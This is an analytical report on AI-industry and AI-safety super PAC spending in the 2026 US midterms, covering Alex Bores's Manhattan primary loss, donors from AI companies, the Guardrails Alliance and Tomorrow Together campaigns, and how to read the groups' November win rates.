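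Other totals cover fewer or more groups. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the Leading the Future and Public First networks alone, excluding Larsen and DREAM NYC. That was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Just before the vote, NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* put Public First's share at roughly $12 million. Outside groups of every kind spent more than $40 million, according to Gizmodo, including money for Lasher that was unrelated to AI companies. More than $26 million of that went to ads, according to the ad-tracking firm AdImpact.

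If Think Big spent $8.15 million, Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, almost $2 million less than Transformer's later figure. The refund the PAC received from an ad vendor may explain part of the difference, if some counts subtract it and others don't. Either way, outside groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

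### Palantir, "doomers" and the charge that Anthropic owned him

Leading the Future would probably have helped Bores with Manhattan Democrats by attacking him for regulating AI, so Think Big's ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir instead. This was awkward for a group whose donors include Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale. But voters in a liberal district were likely to dislike any connection to immigration raids, and few would have known who was paying for the ads.

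Think Big also sent mailers. According to BeInCrypto, some claimed that associates of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, were supporting Bores's campaign. Others used the word "doomer," an insult from online arguments about AI for people who expect it to cause a catastrophe. Bores's campaign ridiculed the group for mailing the word to New Yorkers who had never heard it. Leading the Future also described the views of Public First and Anthropic as "doomerism" (The Verge, 2026).

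A third message was that Anthropic had bought Bores. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told the Associated Press that his group had predicted from the first day that Anthropic, its investors and its "dark-money groups" would spend millions on Bores. Bores's rivals found this message much more useful than the mailers. Lasher said in an early June debate that Bores was telling voters only half the story, mentioning the AI company trying to defeat him but not Anthropic or a cryptocurrency billionaire (Fortune, 2026). Schlossberg said Bores was caught up in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

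Lasher said that Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect Bores. This was wrong about the company, which had forbidden Public First Action to use the company's gift in elections, but it was closer to the truth about Anthropic's staff. Counting everything they gave to the Public First super PAC, named Anthropic employees supplied about $4 million of the money that helped Bores, or somewhat over a fifth. Most of the rest came through Public First Action from donors it does not name, so Bores could not show that the charge was exaggerated.

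Brad Carson tried to do so for him. He told Brown and colleagues that his group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave its $20 million. Together, the two figures roughly match the nearly $50 million the group claimed in late February. If accurate, Carson's account is one of the few pieces of public evidence about the unnamed donors. It suggests that much of the early money came from organizations, which would have had donors of their own.

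### What Bores did with the attacks

Bores campaigned on the claim that "AI megadonors" had pledged $10 million to stop him because he had passed a strong law. The message suited a candidate who needed publicity. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, told The Verge that Bores was not especially well known before the AI companies made him a target, and that New York is the most expensive media market in the country, where a candidate would "kill for any bit of air time."

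The attacks brought in money as well as attention. The best evidence is Larsen's statement that he joined the fight because OpenAI had threatened to "make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, so he may have had other reasons, but his explanation fits the timing. Besides backing Bores, his super PAC, You Can Push Back, bought about $863,000 of television ads in the race of Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado, according to its June filing, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance spent its $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to beat Bores, as Wimbish reported in The American Prospect.

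Accounts differ on how much Bores wanted to run on AI. NOTUS called AI regulation the central pillar of his campaign and found it throughout his ads and interviews. According to Nguyen, his campaign had never planned to put AI safety at the center, and the super PACs pushed him into it. Both could be true, since a candidate facing millions of dollars of attacks from AI investors would have good reason to talk about AI. His race differed from the ones in North Carolina and Texas, where the network's ads avoided the subject.

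Schlossberg complained that fake accounts were promoting Bores online. Politico then found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in Bores's favor, and evidence connecting them to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Public First's supporters had good reason to criticize Leading the Future's nonprofit for paying influencers whose posts did not look like ads. But if Politico is right, You Can Push Back, one of Bores's largest supporters, was doing something similar.

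### Donations from AI company employees

Bores also received a good deal of hard money from the AI industry. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given his campaign $186,000, more than they gave any other candidate, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Scott Wiener came next with more than $110,000. The tracker lists the donations by company:

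| Employer | Donations to Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

The Anthropic donations average about $3,300, so most of these donors must have given at or near the $3,500 limit for one election. Across all federal candidates, Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations totaling more than $880,000, or about $12,500 each from around 70 donors. OpenAI's staff had given a little over $300,000, and many of their largest donors seemed to work on safety.

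Bores had other donors from effective altruism and AI safety research. Transformer found that they included employees of Coefficient Giving, effective altruism's largest funder, and of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. They also included staff of Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits that study how to keep AI systems under control. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main donor. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, users urged others in several threads to give to Bores.

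These sums are small beside the $19 million from super PACs, but a campaign can do more with each dollar. It can hire organizers and decide what its own ads say. Federal law also entitles candidates to a station's lowest ad rate in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay whatever the station charges, and the difference is large in New York. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that an outside group can make a mistake the candidate can't correct. He advised funding the campaign fully first, then hoping for a few million dollars from a PAC that stays on message. Bores got much more than that, and the help itself became an issue.

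The hard money strategy has limits. Supporters can multiply their influence only by finding more donors, and a general election contribution doesn't help a candidate who loses the primary. Transformer wrote that these donations would create less distaste among voters than super PACs do. That seems right, although an opponent making mailers about Bankman-Fried's friends could use a list of Bay Area AI researchers funding a Manhattan candidate.

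### DREAM NYC

DREAM NYC was a super PAC that spent money only on Bores. It began with a $50,000 donation from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic. By the end of March, he had given $290,000 of the $402,510 it had raised, according to Transformer. He gave another $500,000 on May 5, bringing his total to $790,000, about two-thirds of the $1.2 million the group had raised by June 3. DREAM NYC's report for April 1 to June 3 lists the May donation but reverses his first and last names and gives $500,000 as his total for the year, which omits his earlier donations.

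The next largest gift was $200,000 from Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding efforts to defeat the candidate Ceron Uribe supported. Two employees of the trading firm Jane Street gave $150,000 between them.

Voters could also learn little about the group's late funding before the primary. On June 3 it had about $104,000 in the bank and had spent $919,000 on ads and mail. A week later its total spending had reached $1.67 million, according to DREAM NYC's June 11 spending report. Unless its vendors were giving it credit, it must have received more than $600,000 in those few days. It did not have to name the donors of that money until a July filing.

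Transformer reported that a watchdog was worried DREAM NYC might be too close to Bores's campaign. Super PACs may not coordinate with candidates, and under FEC rules an ad can count as coordinated if the campaign asked for it or helped decide its content and timing. It can also count if a shared vendor or a former staff member passed on the campaign's private plans. Knowing the candidate or wanting him to win does not make an ad coordinated. A campaign may even publish the messages it would like others to use, and a super PAC may copy them.

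DREAM NYC's filings list payments to consultants for research, communications and mail, but they don't show whether the group coordinated with the campaign. There is no known finding against either. A super PAC that exists to elect one person invites this suspicion, and the rules are loose enough that a careful group can align its work closely with a campaign's without breaking them.

### Why Bores lost

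Lasher won 39% of the vote and Bores 35%. Schlossberg had 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7%, and Conway 6%. Schwalbe had become better known only late in the race. News outlets called the race soon after 10 p.m.

The industry's money might have made the difference. The margin was four points, so Think Big only had to move about one voter in fifty from Bores to Lasher, and $8 million of ads could plausibly do that. City & State named OpenAI among the night's winners, but Vlasto's statement for Leading the Future was not celebratory. Vlasto said the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework.

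Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, thought this was because the group knew it was not responsible. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin's organization campaigns for state AI laws, so he had an interest in making this argument. An unknown candidate with a serious campaign would also have gained support between October and June without the backlash. But it is very unlikely that Bores would have had $19 million in outside help if Leading the Future had not attacked him, so the attacks probably helped him more than they hurt him.

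Lasher's advantages seem a better explanation. He had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and a base on the West Side, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put in $10 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A candidate with that kind of support often beats a less familiar one by more than four points.

The result is much harder to read as a vote against AI safety. The two candidates who had put their names to the RAISE Act together took 74% of the vote, and Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. This was bad luck for Bores, or perhaps a general difficulty with running on a popular issue. If nearly everyone in a primary likes AI regulation, every serious candidate can support it, and voters who care about it have less reason to choose the candidate who wrote the law.

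There is also little sign that voters were choosing on AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had grown in importance to voters faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. People in the district who spoke to The New Yorker were just as concerned with the cost of living, Israel, resisting Trump and the future of their party. Bores did better than a candidate with one unusual issue normally would, though the extra support may have come as much from the publicity and the ads as from the issue.

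The remaining possible explanation for Bores's loss is the spending on his own side. Bores and Lasher were about even in the Emerson poll of May 21, when Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3 million at most. It then spent around $12 million more, and Bores lost by four points. This suggests that the last several million dollars helped him very little, but it does not show that the money hurt him. One poll has a wide margin of error, Think Big was doubling its attacks over the same period, and without the extra ads he might have lost by ten points. The late spending also made it easier for Lasher to describe himself, as he did in a June debate, as the candidate without a big AI company behind him.

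### What each side got for its money

Leading the Future kept Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but the candidate who won in his place also supported the act. Before the vote, Bores wrote in The Nation that if the attack ads succeeded, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse and every congressional office." By his own test, his loss was a serious blow to the cause of AI safety. But on the same day, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state senate after months of criticizing AI super PACs, which is some evidence against Bores's prediction.

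Carson had chosen an easier test, telling NOTUS that even a loss by a "very narrow margin" would prove there was political support for AI regulation, though he warned against reading too much into the result. He told the Associated Press about Lasher, "He's very good on AI issues too. We win either way." He was probably right on policy, but if either man would have been a good vote on AI, the network did not need to spend $15 million to get one.

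It might have spent the money anyway for two reasons. One is that a member of Congress who understands the technology and has written a law about it is more useful than one who only votes the right way. Bores could have drafted bills and explained them to colleagues, which a sympathetic generalist might never do. Donors in AI safety lost that prospect, which they had good reason to value highly.

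The other reason is the signal to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." Public First can't say that, but it can say that when the industry attacked a legislator for writing an AI law, the group defended him with nearly twice as much money. That should somewhat reassure a state legislator considering a similar bill, though Bores still lost and spent the last weeks of the campaign answering questions about who was helping him.

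Lasher, the winner, was not an obvious ally of the network. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that had taken a strong interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

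## Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the later pro-regulation groups

Five days before the Manhattan vote, two progressive organizers launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supported strict AI rules and opposed favoring any AI company. Tomorrow Together followed in September 2026. Like Public First, both groups wanted regulation, but they had little interest in seeking Republican allies. In the general election, they campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry, and all of those candidates lost.

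### Guardrails Alliance

The founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, came from the left of the Democratic Party. Thomas had cofounded UltraViolet, a women's rights group. Hunt-Hendrix, a granddaughter of the Texas oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, had spent years organizing wealthy donors for progressive causes. Their group calls itself populist, according to Blavity, which quotes Thomas on the need to stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. The group sought strong AI safety rules, workers' rights, and less political spending by billionaires.

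Technology employees, labor unions and parents supplied the money. The group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million for the midterms, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). But Axios reported in July that the super PAC's first filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash. Its $250,000 in ads for Alex Bores expl ​ain only a small part of the gap. The $5 million may have included pledges or money in its sister group, Guardrails Action.

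Either way, it could not match Leading the Future's spending. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, described a cheaper plan, which was to tell people who already disliked AI where the industry was spending its money. If voters punish candidates for taking the industry's help, its spending partly hurts the candidates it supports.

The group also organized workers inside the companies. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers. This was probably a second gift, since Gage still counted $25 million from Brockman and his wife in November. Curi credits Guardrails Alliance with a large role in rallying the workers, though other people were also pressing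 Brockman. If the group deserves even a tenth of the credit, it cost Leading the Future $2.5 million, more than twice what Guardrails Alliance then spent on its first general election ads.

It announced those ads on October 7. They cost $1.2 million and ran online and on streaming television against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Two were Republicans, and the third was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat with a democratic socialist challenger. The same day, Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Guardrails Action was using Fairshake's method, which the AI industry had already copied, against that industry.

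### Tomorrow Together

Tomorrow Together's founders were better connected to the party's leadership. Rob Flaherty had run digital strategy for President Biden and worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy had been a communications director for Bernie Sanders. They wanted to show other Democrats, some of whose largest donors were funding the industry's super PACs, that attacking technology companies wins votes. "It's as much an experiment as it is an ad buy," Flaherty told Politico, as quoted in Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

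It is unclear who paid for the experiment. The group's report covering Election Day was due on December 3, but no known filing identifies its donors. Gage attributes the two groups' money to technology workers, teachers' unions and "Democratic party donors." The first two fund Guardrails Alliance, so the third presumably refers to Tomorrow Together's donors, but the filings Gage cites for this are from Guardrails Alliance.

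The group's first campaign cost $4 million and attacked four House Republicans for voting in May 2025 to block state AI laws. In some ads, it warned that chatbots could "groom" children and blamed the Republicans for obstructing state safety laws. In others, it linked the vote to data centers, lost jobs and "the end of the world." The ads closed with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours."

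Tomorrow Together used that slogan to link AI rules to opposition to data centers. Voters worried about their electric bills or their children's chatbots could conclude that politicians had sided with rich companies against them. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes polls that the firm Workbench Strategy conducted for the group. In all four districts, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. They were also more concerned about efforts to block state AI laws than about data centers. Tomorrow Together commissioned the polls and released them to promote its ads, so they are weak evidence that preemption affects how people vote, but they help explain why the group built its campaign around a vote that few people had noticed at the time.

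The charge was accurate but a little unfair, because the four had voted for Trump's whole budget bill, in which the moratorium was one of hundreds of provisions. Nearly every other House Republican had also voted for the bill, but Tomorrow Together chose to target four in swing districts.

On October 23 the group added $2.5 million in ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). It needed a different argument against them because both were among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium.

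### Ten candidates, all beaten

Both groups announced their spending by ad campaign, without breaking it down by electoral race. News reports on October 13 and October 29 of a $4 million House campaign appear to describe a single purchase, since that amount plus the $2.5 million for the Senate equals the $6.5 million that ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported after the election.

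| Date | Group | Targets | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Guardrails Alliance | Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st; Jay Feely (R), Arizona 1st; Jimmy Gomez (D), California 34th | $1.2 million for all three |
| October 13 | Tomorrow Together | Derrick Van Orden (R), Wisconsin 3rd; Juan Ciscomani (R), Arizona 6th; Rob Bresnahan (R), Pennsylvania 8th; Tom Barrett (R), Michigan 7th | $4 million for all four |
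| October 23 | Tomorrow Together | Jon Husted (R), Ohio, Senate; Roger Marshall (R), Kansas, Senate | $2.5 million for both |
| After October 7 | Guardrails Alliance | Jon Husted (R), Ohio, Senate; Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st | Separate from the $1.2 million |

If each group split its money evenly, Tomorrow Together would have spent about $1 million on each of its House races, and Guardrails Alliance $400,000 on each of the first three it entered. Gage sums up the record as "11 for 11," which counts Husted twice. The two groups beat ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

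Gage also warns that most of these defeats came in a wave year, when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine Republicans had a 90% chance of losing without any of these ads, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time. Races in a wave year tend to move together, which makes nine losses even more likely. The 90% figure may be close to right for an endangered Republican that year, since the party's main House and Senate super PACs rarely backed a winner.

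Husted was in trouble long before either group advertised against him. In August, *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* (Trau, 2026) reported on a memo in which national Republicans worried about his race against Sherrod Brown, the former senator whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024. *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (ABC News, 2026) covered the same fears. *Greens take on Husted in $9M Ohio Senate race ad campaign* (Cama, 2026) reported that three environmental groups were meanwhile spending $9 million on ads tying Husted to a utility company scandal. Tomorrow Together spent less than a third of that amount in Ohio and Kansas combined.

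There is less evidence on whether the other candidates were behind. Raw Story described the four House incumbents as vulnerable and their races as tight. The case that Marshall was losing is the weakest, because Kansas had elected only Republicans to the Senate since the 1930s. Still, a group that enters a race eleven days before the vote has usually seen polls suggesting that its money might matter.

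The message was also common in other campaigns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, and put spending on such ads at about $60 million by some estimates. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Its examples from 2026 include an ad attacking Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight wanted Democrats to adopt this message and may have counted generously, but even a much lower total would make the two groups a small part of this advertising. Republicans also lost in places the two groups had not targeted. One was South Carolina, where Leading the Future lost its largest general election bet, on a Senate seat (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

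Gomez's defeat is the most interesting result, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain why a Democrat lost to a challenger from the left. Leading the Future supported him and Guardrails Alliance opposed him, so the race was the closest to a direct test of whether the industry's help had become a liability. But Gomez had beaten another challenger from the left by less than three points in 2022. A few hundred thousand dollars of online ads against him may have decided the race, or he might have lost without them.

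### How the model differs from Public First's

| | Public First network | Guardrails Alliance | Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party balance | A super PAC for each party | Attacked four Republicans and one Democrat | Attacked only Republicans |
| Donors | A nonprofit that does not name its donors, plus named individuals, mostly Anthropic staff | AI industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors | Not publicly known |
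| Issues in the ads | Often Trump, immigration or the cost of living | AI billionaires' spending, in its ads for Bores | Chatbots and children, data centers, jobs, catastrophe |
| Attack or support | About 5% of its super PACs' ad money went to attacks | Supported Bores, then attacked | Attacked |

Ganapathy said that Republicans were "on the wrong side of an 80-20 issue." Chris Stewart of Public First had used nearly the same numbers to argue that AI safeguards were barely partisan. Both could be right about public opinion and still draw opposite conclusions, because a party can gain by being identified with a popular issue, while a lobbyist who needs 60 votes in the Senate would prefer that neither party was.

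Treating AI regulation as a Democratic issue made winning easier in 2026. Tomorrow Together backed no Republicans, while most of those Public First backed lost. But this approach may be a disadvantage when Congress writes a law. A threat changes a politician's behavior only if he can escape it by doing what the group wants, and a swing-district Republican who votes for AI rules has little reason to think that a Democratic super PAC will leave him alone. Gomez could have avoided an attack by keeping his distance from Leading the Future, but Van Orden probably couldn't have avoided one by any vote on AI. Trump opposes strong regulation and will be in the White House until January 2029, so the movement will need some Republicans, and Public First at least offers them a reward for their support.

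Public First's leaders rarely mentioned catastrophe, and the Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the names of the group's PACs didn't suggest a connection to AI. But Tomorrow Together, run by two ordinary Democratic operatives, mentioned the end of the world in its ads. David Shor, the head of data science at Blue Rose Research, thought that politicians willing to talk in a "sci-fi register" would do very well. The November results can't confirm that because the ads also covered children, jobs and electric bills, but the results make Public First's caution look less necessary than it did in February.

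Naming the issue in ads is also useful after the election. A newly elected Democrat who benefited from ads about state AI laws has some reason to think voters elected her to protect those laws, whereas Valerie Foushee's ads in North Carolina gave her no such reason. The risk in combining AI issues is that Congress could make data centers pay for their own power, as the Workbench polls found voters wanted, without changing how advanced models are tested. Many voters would then consider the problem solved, even though people who fear losing control of AI would have gained almost nothing.

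Attacks are simpler to run than endorsements. The group needs no questionnaire and doesn't have to defend its candidate's other views, and the winner doesn't have to explain who bought her ads. But she also owes the group less. Tomorrow Together unseated six opponents and can only hope that their successors will give AI as much attention as its ads did. After the election, it started a $1.1 million research project on how Democrats should talk about AI before 2028, which should give it a reason to stay in touch with them.

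### Whether anyone called them a front

No prominent critic seems to have accused either group of being a front for effective altruists or an AI company. Public First did face such accusations, and Sledge treated it as one of two networks funded by AI executives.

Guardrails Alliance took donations from AI company employees, which could have drawn the same accusation that similar donations drew against Public First. Its founders and unions made the accusation harder to bring. The difference probably lies in the size of the gifts and who else gave. A teachers' union has its own reasons to worry about AI and is plainly independent of Anthropic.

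Tomorrow Together is less certain to escape that criticism, because nobody can yet compare its donors with Public First's. It was also only weeks old on Election Day, and the Republicans it attacked could more easily reply that it was a Democratic group trying to elect Democrats.

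## The November 2026 general election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, but the AI super PACs contributed little to the result. Leading the Future lost the race on which it had spent the most, a Senate race in South Carolina. The Democrats whom Public First supported won, but at least half of the Republicans its super PAC had supported lost. Both networks had spent most of their money in the primaries and spent very little on the races that decided control of Congress.

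By the morning after the election, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Republican Senate seats that had changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, which by some measures would be their best result since Watergate.

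### How much each side spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they cover different groups.

Transformer's tracker of independent expenditures by super PACs that focus on AI showed a total of $72.3 million on November 6, according to Gage. Leading the Future's side had spent $27.9 million, and the groups that wanted regulation had spent $44.4 million. The industry had raised more, but its opponents spent more on ads for and against federal candidates. Of the $125 million that Koltai counted, Leading the Future spent less than a quarter on such ads.

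Leading the Future's opponents could spend so much partly because its early threats brought in donors. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, began giving after he saw the group's fundraising, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). He did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions on that industry.

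Public First's two party-aligned super PACs spent $26.4 million of the $44.4 million. Most of the rest came from Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance and the two other super PACs that had supported Alex Bores. More than two-fifths of the total went to helping Bores, who was out of the race by the end of June.

Stan reported that Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, shows a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White includes about $2.1 million from the conservative coalition Alliance for a Better Future, an amount Transformer's total may leave out. Her figure for South Carolina is also nearly $900,000 higher. Those two differences would explain about $3 million of the $6.7 million gap. The trackers may also handle refunds and amended reports differently.

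Public First puts its spending at more than $63 million, well over twice what its super PACs reported spending on ads. The other $37 million or so presumably paid for the nonprofit's issue ads, its work in state races and its grants to other groups. This is plausible because the nonprofit had announced a $15 million project for Republicans alone, but it can't be confirmed from FEC filings.

The network also said that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Its super PACs reported supporting only 13, so the 17 must include people it helped in other ways. Scott Wiener, whom Gage counts among the network's winners, is probably one of them.

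| Amount | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Mid-October | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors | Curi |
| $72.3 million | November 6 | Ads by AI super PACs on both sides | Transformer, via Gage |
| $79 million | November 5 | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Tech Influence Watch, via Stan |
| More than $63 million | After the election | Everything the Public First network spent | Public First |
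| $26.4 million | December 1 | Ads by Public First's two party super PACs | Transformer |

In the final weeks before an election, super PACs must report ad spending within a day, so the November totals for ads should be nearly complete. The reports due on December 3 cover Election Day and mainly add information about donors and bank balances.

### South Carolina

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. By the end of the campaign it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left, according to WIRED reporting cited by Stan.

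The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two of the industry's super PACs supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." The industry's support may have made the nickname more believable, but Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas and Texas, so Graham might well have lost anyway.

Sources give different totals for spending on the race. Stan gives $4.8 million, Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million in early November, and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million. White's figure covers both the primary runoff, which Graham won, and the general election, which she lost.

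Hashim calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, while Gage counts three and says the group lost them all. The other two were Montana's 1st District, where it spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, and North Carolina's 1st, where it spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout. White reports that the Buckhout money went into her primary, so her defeat belongs on the list only if one includes candidates the group helped to nominate, not just those it helped in the general election.

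Leading the Future had one success outside the safe seats, in Florida's 25th District. It supported Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, who beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

### Public First's Republicans

Singer and three other Republicans supported by Defending Our Values, the network's Republican super PAC, lost in November. The others were Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer in Texas and Rhett Marques in Alabama. Gage describes Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception among the network's Republicans, but she does not list Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern or John Cowan, who were running in strongly Republican territory.

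The same qualification applies to the common claim that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. That claim comes from Fortune's tally of the closest races, as Stan notes, and the tally mostly excludes Republicans in safe seats.

In 2026, Democrats won the seats that De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques were running for, even though Republicans had redrawn the districts to favor their own party. All three candidates had seemed like reasonable choices in the spring, when the primary looked harder to win than the general election. A super PAC that helps nominate someone in such a district expects to have an ally in Congress for years.

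The PAC did little to save its nominees. White reports that the network spent $960,000 to help Marques in his primary. Transformer's tracker showed the same total for him in December, so the PAC seems to have spent nothing on his general election. Its reported spending on De La Cruz also came before his May runoff. Given the size of the swing, more money in October might have been wasted, but the decision fits poorly with Brad Carson's promise that nobody who backed AI safeguards would stand alone.

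Among the Democrats, Brian Poindexter won in Ohio and Bob Brooks won in Pennsylvania. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, whom the network had spent $600,000 opposing. This was probably the network's best result of the night, although You Can Push Back had also spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in his primary, and Evans was an obvious target for Democrats in a good year.

### Why win rates mislead

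A super PAC can raise its win rate by choosing races its candidates are likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

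The same method works for Leading the Future. In October, Curi reported that the network had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, or at least 42 candidates. At least six lost during the year: Jesse Jackson Jr. in a primary, and Graham, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez in November. If there were exactly 42 candidates and the other 36 all won, the network could advertise a win rate of 86%, even though it lost all three races that Gage calls competitive.

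The November results were a weak test of the AI networks' spending. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, and Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election. Of that $58.1 million, about $2.9 million went to contested general election races. The other $55 million went to primaries or to seats where the favorite was likely to win with or without the ads.

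The figures in White's *Election results*, a snapshot from election night, seem to contradict this because they combine crypto and AI super PACs. They show that 83% of these groups' general election spending was in competitive races, meaning those that forecasters rated "Toss-up" or "Lean." Most of it was crypto money, including more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and AI groups spent far less.

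By the next morning, 12 competitive races had results, and the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, so 73% of their spending was on the losing side. Ohio accounted for $64 million of that. Without Ohio, they had spent about $10.7 million on the losing side, and 73% of the remaining spending was on the winning side.

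White's count also puts AI groups that disagree with each other on one side. Nine of the 12 races can be sorted by the AI group that supported the winner or loser:

| AI group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Nebraska, Senate; Colorado 8th | Alabama 2nd |
| Leading the Future | None | South Carolina, Senate; North Carolina 1st |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, Senate |

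White describes the Alliance for a Better Future's Kansas ad as promoting AI and warning that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. That description fits Gage's label, "pro-AI group," better than the alliance's endorsement of Blackburn's bill does.

Public First has the best record in the table, with two wins in three races, but about $20 million of its super PACs' $26.4 million, or 76%, went to supporting Bores and the four defeated Republicans or attacking those Republicans' primary rivals. Without the Bores race, the share was about 44%. The network's announced record of 10 out of 17 is an accurate count of candidates, but it gives Bores, on whom the network spent $15 million, the same weight as Ricketts, on whom it spent $263,000 by White's count.

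Separating safe seats from competitive ones is also imperfect because it relies on forecasts. In a wave election, some seats rated safe turn out to be competitive, and a group gets no credit for winning a race that became close after the last rating. This method is still much better than counting every victory equally.

### The national swing

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than anything related to AI. Public First had chosen Democrats and Republicans for supposedly similar views, and in the close races the Democrats won while nearly all the Republicans lost. Leading the Future, which wanted the opposite policies, had similar results. Susan Collins lost in Maine after decades in the Senate, and voters' opinions of AI are an unlikely explanation.

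Exit polls pointed to voters' anger about the price of gas and groceries, the conflict with Iran and corruption in the Trump administration, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI backlash needs a plan*. Newton also saw discontent with the administration's embrace of the technology industry, so AI may have contributed to the swing alongside these causes.

### Data centers on the ballot

Local votes on data centers are the clearest evidence of anger about AI, because interpreting them doesn't require guessing why voters preferred one candidate to another. Voters in 10 states decided 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

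But the places were not a random sample of the country, because local opponents usually have to organize to get a measure on the ballot, and they are most likely to do that where a project is already unpopular. A record of 40 out of 41 shows that opposition was strong in those places and probably crossed party lines, but it doesn't show how many voters elsewhere chose a senator because of the issue.

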